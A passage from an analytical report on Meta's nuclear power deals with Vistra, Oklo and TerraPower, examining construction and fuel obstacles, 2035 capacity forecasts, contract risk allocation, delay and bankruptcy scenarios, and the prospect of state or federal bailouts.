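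TerraPower has found more customers. It expects to have a Natrium reactor running in Britain by 2034, producing power for less than £100 per megawatt-hour (Twidale, *Gates-backed TerraPower targets British nuclear power plant start by 2034*, 2026). An agreement with SK Innovation could lead to the first Natrium in South Korea (nuclear-news, *USA government handing out $billions to X-energy and TerraPower*, 2026). In September, TerraPower also chose suppliers for another 12 sets of equipment and services for Kemmerer (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower selects more suppliers for Natrium components*, 2026). If these orders become firm, the suppliers will have a reason to invest in production lines.

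Small units also limit the financial damage from a mistake. Oklo could sell power from its first Aurora while it built the next, whereas Vogtle's owners had spent most of the project's money before either new reactor brought in revenue.

Perhaps the biggest difference is the customer. The $89 per megawatt-hour that scared off Utah's towns is about what Meta may already be paying for power from Vistra's old plants. Meta can also afford much more. If a reactor's power cost $50 per megawatt-hour more than the alternative, supplying a constant 1 GW would cost an extra $438 million a year:

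8.76 million MWh × $50 = $438 million

The million chips that Meta plans to install at Prometheus would cost about $60 billion at $60,000 each. A company that spends this much on computers can tolerate expensive electricity, but delays in getting power are a bigger problem and harder to fix with money.

### What could delay them

Nobody has run TerraPower's or Oklo's design as a commercial plant. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’ Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reports that TerraPower still plans to put Kemmerer into service in 2031, but the company has to find a new main contractor first. Fuel is another obstacle, since TerraPower depends on an enrichment plant in South Africa that doesn't exist yet, and Oklo has announced enough fuel for only five reactors.

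American suppliers are also out of practice. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* counts ten reactors that started construction in 2025, nine in China and one in Russia. Over the past decade, 94 percent of the reactors that started construction were Chinese or Russian designs. A factory that has never made a vessel for a sodium-cooled reactor will probably get some of the first ones wrong.

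In Ohio, Oklo also needs permission to connect to the grid, and it can't sell power until it is connected. POWER Magazine reported that the grid operator, PJM, had more than 150 GW of proposed projects waiting for a connection when Meta announced the deals. Developers had withdrawn many others after learning that they would have to pay for grid upgrades costing billions of dollars.

In Lam's article, Jules Kortenhorst, co-chair of the Energy Transitions Commission, says that the estimated cost of building small American reactors has risen in a few years from $3,000–$10,000 per kilowatt to $12,000–$15,000. At the newer estimates, Meta's first two Natriums would cost $8 billion to $10 billion, and all 3,960 MW would cost $48 billion to $59 billion. Nobody has announced funding on that scale. Just before the Meta deals, S&P Global (2025) quoted the view that money was reaching technology and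 project development, but not in the amounts needed to build a power plant. Meta's disclosed payments to Oklo and TerraPower are mainly for such development.

### What forecasters expect by 2035

Recent forecasts are optimistic about nuclear power in general but much less so about small reactors in the next decade. McCarthy reports in *Nuclear energy could be in for a big decade* that BloombergNEF, an energy research company, expects global nuclear capacity to grow 44 percent to 535 GW by 2036. But nearly all the 76 reactors BloombergNEF counts as under construction are large conventional ones. Two smaller, advanced reactors were under way in the United States.

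The International Energy Agency's latest outlook puts global nuclear capacity at 583 to 592 GW in 2035 under present or stated policies. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) reports that the agency raised its projections, with much of the increase in China and the United States. These totals include every kind of reactor, and the agency calls them scenarios, not forecasts.

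The Energy Transitions Commission expects small reactors to be widely deployed only in the late 2030s and 2040s, and only if costs fall. Michael Liebreich, who founded the research firm that became BloombergNEF, is more dismissive. *Nuclear needs to build up to 8,000 SMRs just to catch up* (Parkinson, 2026) covers a speech he gave, and its headline suggests there might be five by 2035, while Meta's two small-reactor deals alone call for 24. Parkinson writes for a renewable energy news site and is critical of nuclear power.

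In 2025, Bloomberg Intelligence expected the United States to add only 9 GW of nuclear capacity of any kind in the next decade, with small reactors spreading widely only after 2035, Bloomberg (2025) reported. Meta's new reactors would make up 44 percent of that capacity. The forecast predates Meta's deals and may now be too low. By January 2026, companies had announced about 45 GW of small reactors for data centers, according to the New Nuclear Watch Institute (2026), so most of them would have to be late or canceled for the forecast to be right.

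The outlook is better over the longer term. The International Atomic Energy Agency projects 120 to 284 GW of small reactors worldwide by 2060, according to *IAEA's projections suggest there could be 1,000 SMRs by 2060* (Hunt, 2026), which gives no figure for 2035.

Meta would be doing well if the five Auroras for which Oklo has ordered fuel and the first two Natriums were running by the end of 2035. Together they would provide 1,065 MW, or 27 percent of the planned new reactor capacity. It is also quite possible that none of the new reactors will be running by then.

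### Who carries the risk under each contract?

Meta pays Vistra for power it delivers, so Vistra presumably covers any overrun on the uprates, and Meta pays nothing for their extra output until it exists. Meta pays Oklo and TerraPower some of the money years before they can deliver anything.

| | Vistra | Oklo | TerraPower |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Meta pays | On delivery | Partly before delivery | During early development |
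| Is the seller bound to build? | Uprates are subject to conditions | No | No disclosed obligation |
| Who pays first if construction overruns? | Vistra's shareholders | Oklo's shareholders | The plant's owner, not yet known |
| What does Meta lose in a delay? | The planned uprate power | New power and the use of its prepayment | New power and the use of its development money |
| Disclosed ways out | Termination rights on the uprates | Oklo can decide not to build | Meta has rights to the later units, with no disclosed duty to buy |

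Eric Chung, a partner at the consultancy West Monroe, took a similar view in January. He told POWER Magazine that the Vistra deal looked like a traditional power purchase agreement, while "it seems Meta is absorbing cost and schedule risk" with Oklo and TerraPower. He stressed that he did not know the terms.

Chung is clearly right about the money Meta pays early, but he may overstate Meta's exposure to the much larger construction costs. Oklo plans to own its reactors, so unless the contract lets it raise the price, its shareholders will pay for an overrun until they run out of money. TerraPower may sell its plants to a utility or another owner. Meta therefore probably risks only what it has already paid and whatever it later chooses to spend on rescuing the project.

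Four undisclosed terms would settle most of this:

- **Caps.** If Meta promised TerraPower a fixed sum, TerraPower pays when site studies or engineering cost more than planned. If Meta promised a share of the costs, it pays for part of any increase.
- **Milestones.** Meta could release money in stages, for example when Oklo applies for a license and again when the NRC grants it. A developer that stalled early would then have received only a little.
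- **Refunds.** Meta might get its prepayment back in cash, as a claim on the fuel or not at all.
- **Exit rights.** Large contracts often have a final date after which the buyer can walk away. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these do, or whether Meta must buy the power at any price.

### If the first units are two years late

This is close to what the record suggests. Assume that five Auroras start in 2032 and two Natriums in 2034, each two years after the best-case date. At a capacity factor of 90 percent, the missing energy is:

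1,065 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.90 × 2 ≈ 16.8 million MWh

Meta would have to get this power elsewhere, but it might save money by doing so. If power from the new reactors cost $100 per megawatt-hour and market power cost $60, both hypothetical prices, Meta would spend about $670 million less during the delay. But it would lose the use of its early payments, which for a $100 million prepayment at 8 percent interest comes to about $17 million over two years. It would also have no new clean power to claim. If gas plants filled the gap, they would emit about 6.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

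The reactors' owners would lose more. Scaling Vogtle's $100 million a month by capacity gives about $31 million a month for the two Natriums, or $750 million over two years. This estimate is crude because a small plant needs fewer workers but has many of the same fixed costs. At this year's rate, Oklo would keep spending $120 million to $150 million a year on its operations, with no income from Ohio.

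Federal taxpayers would lose little, since the main tax credits for new reactors pay out only when a plant is finished or producing power. Customers in PJM could be worse off even though they are not parties to the deals. PJM buys about 138,000 MW of capacity, so if not having five Aurora reactors raised the auction price by just $1 per megawatt-day, customers would pay about $50 million more a year. If the price were already at its cap, they would have a less reliable grid instead.

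### If nobody orders the later Natriums

TerraPower would need firm orders for the six later units by about 2030 to finish them by 2035, but its first plant, at Kemmerer, won't have run by then. Meta could decide by that point that it doesn't want the later units. It may well not order them in time, because a buyer without an urgent need would be sensible to wait.

Meta would lose very little. Its rights to the energy would expire or stay unused, and the companies have not disclosed any payment for those rights. The announced total would fall by 2,070 MW.

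TerraPower's investors would suffer most, because the company needs a series of orders to bring its costs down. If it spent $1 billion on engineering and factories for the series, the cost per reactor would be $125 million over eight reactors but $500 million, or about $1,450 per kilowatt, over two. Meta would pay some of the higher cost too if the contract for the first pair lets TerraPower pass on its costs. British or Korean orders could replace Meta's.

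Taxpayers would lose nothing directly unless DOE had lent money for the factories. Some U.S. electricity customers would miss out on about 16 million MWh a year of new supply, but no one can say which ones because the companies haven't chosen sites.

### If a developer runs out of money

Bankruptcy is less likely than a delay but would do the most damage. Oklo has $3.1 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover its running costs for many years. Scott noted in November that Oklo has not disclosed what its first Aurora will cost, so outsiders can't tell how many reactors the money would build. TerraPower's investors would probably have to cover any cost overrun at Kemmerer before they could fund Meta's reactors.

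If Oklo failed before construction began, Meta could lose most of what it had paid. A court would usually pay lenders with collateral first, then divide what was left among everyone else. If Meta had no collateral and recovered 30 cents on the dollar, it would lose $70 million of a $100 million prepayment. Some of the money might already have gone to Centrus, which Oklo is paying in advance for fuel.

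It would be harder for Meta to withdraw if a project failed halfway through construction. The company would have to choose between losing its money and paying to finish the plant. Vogtle's owners faced that choice after Westinghouse's bankruptcy and kept building. The owners of the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, who had ordered two reactors of the same design, gave up in 2017 after spending about $9 billion. State law had let them charge customers in advance, and customers are still paying for the reactors, which won't produce power for years, if ever.

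Shareholders would probably lose everything in a bankruptcy at any stage. The completion and price guarantees that TerraPower plans to get from Hyundai would help, but they might not hold, since Westinghouse failed to keep its promise of a largely fixed price to Vogtle's owners. Taxpayers would lose any grants or loans that DOE had made. Under present arrangements, Ohio's electricity customers would owe nothing for the abandoned plant, though they would do without its capacity.

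### Would states have to rescue the projects?

The current arrangements for who pays can change. Chung asked what would happen if large overruns led the companies to seek help from the Ohio and Pennsylvania legislatures. He pointed out that New Hampshire and Connecticut had passed laws making customers subsidize the Seabrook and Millstone nuclear plants. Ohio tried something similar for Perry and Davis-Besse with House Bill 6, the law at the center of the state's bribery scandal.

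Those precedents mostly concern plants that already existed. Seabrook's costs bankrupted its main owner in 1988, after the reactor was complete, and Millstone had run for decades before Connecticut helped it. A working plant has employees, pays local taxes and produces power that people would miss, so its owner can make a strong case to politicians. Utah's towns left the NuScale project before it was built. An unbuilt Aurora would have little more political support than NuScale's project did, although a half-finished campus with 700 construction workers might have much more.

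Meta's 20-year contracts make another bailout request for Perry and Davis-Besse less likely, and the House Bill 6 scandal would make Ohio's legislators wary of adding another charge to electricity bills to support nuclear plants.

TerraPower's choice of site could matter more, because in much of the country a utility can own a power plant and ask state regulators to let it recover the cost from customers. If such a utility owned Meta's Natrium reactors, its other customers might have to pay for overruns unless the contract made Meta pay. Oklo's Ohio project doesn't raise this problem, because Oklo plans to sell its power in a competitive market.

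The federal government is the most likely to rescue a project that runs short of money. Tim Echols, a Georgia regulator who oversaw Vogtle, told S&P Global that he would vote for another reactor only with "a federal backstop against overruns". DOE has already added $1 billion for X-energy's Texas plant when it needed more money, bringing the total for the plant to about $2.15 billion, according to nuclear-news. The government has promoted Kemmerer and the first Auroras so heavily that it would be reluctant to let them fail.

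Chung wants Meta and its partners to publish some of their terms, so that people can discuss such a rescue before anyone needs it. That is reasonable once either company in a deal applies for public money, though it would be a lot to ask for a purely private contract. DOE could make disclosure a condition of its help.
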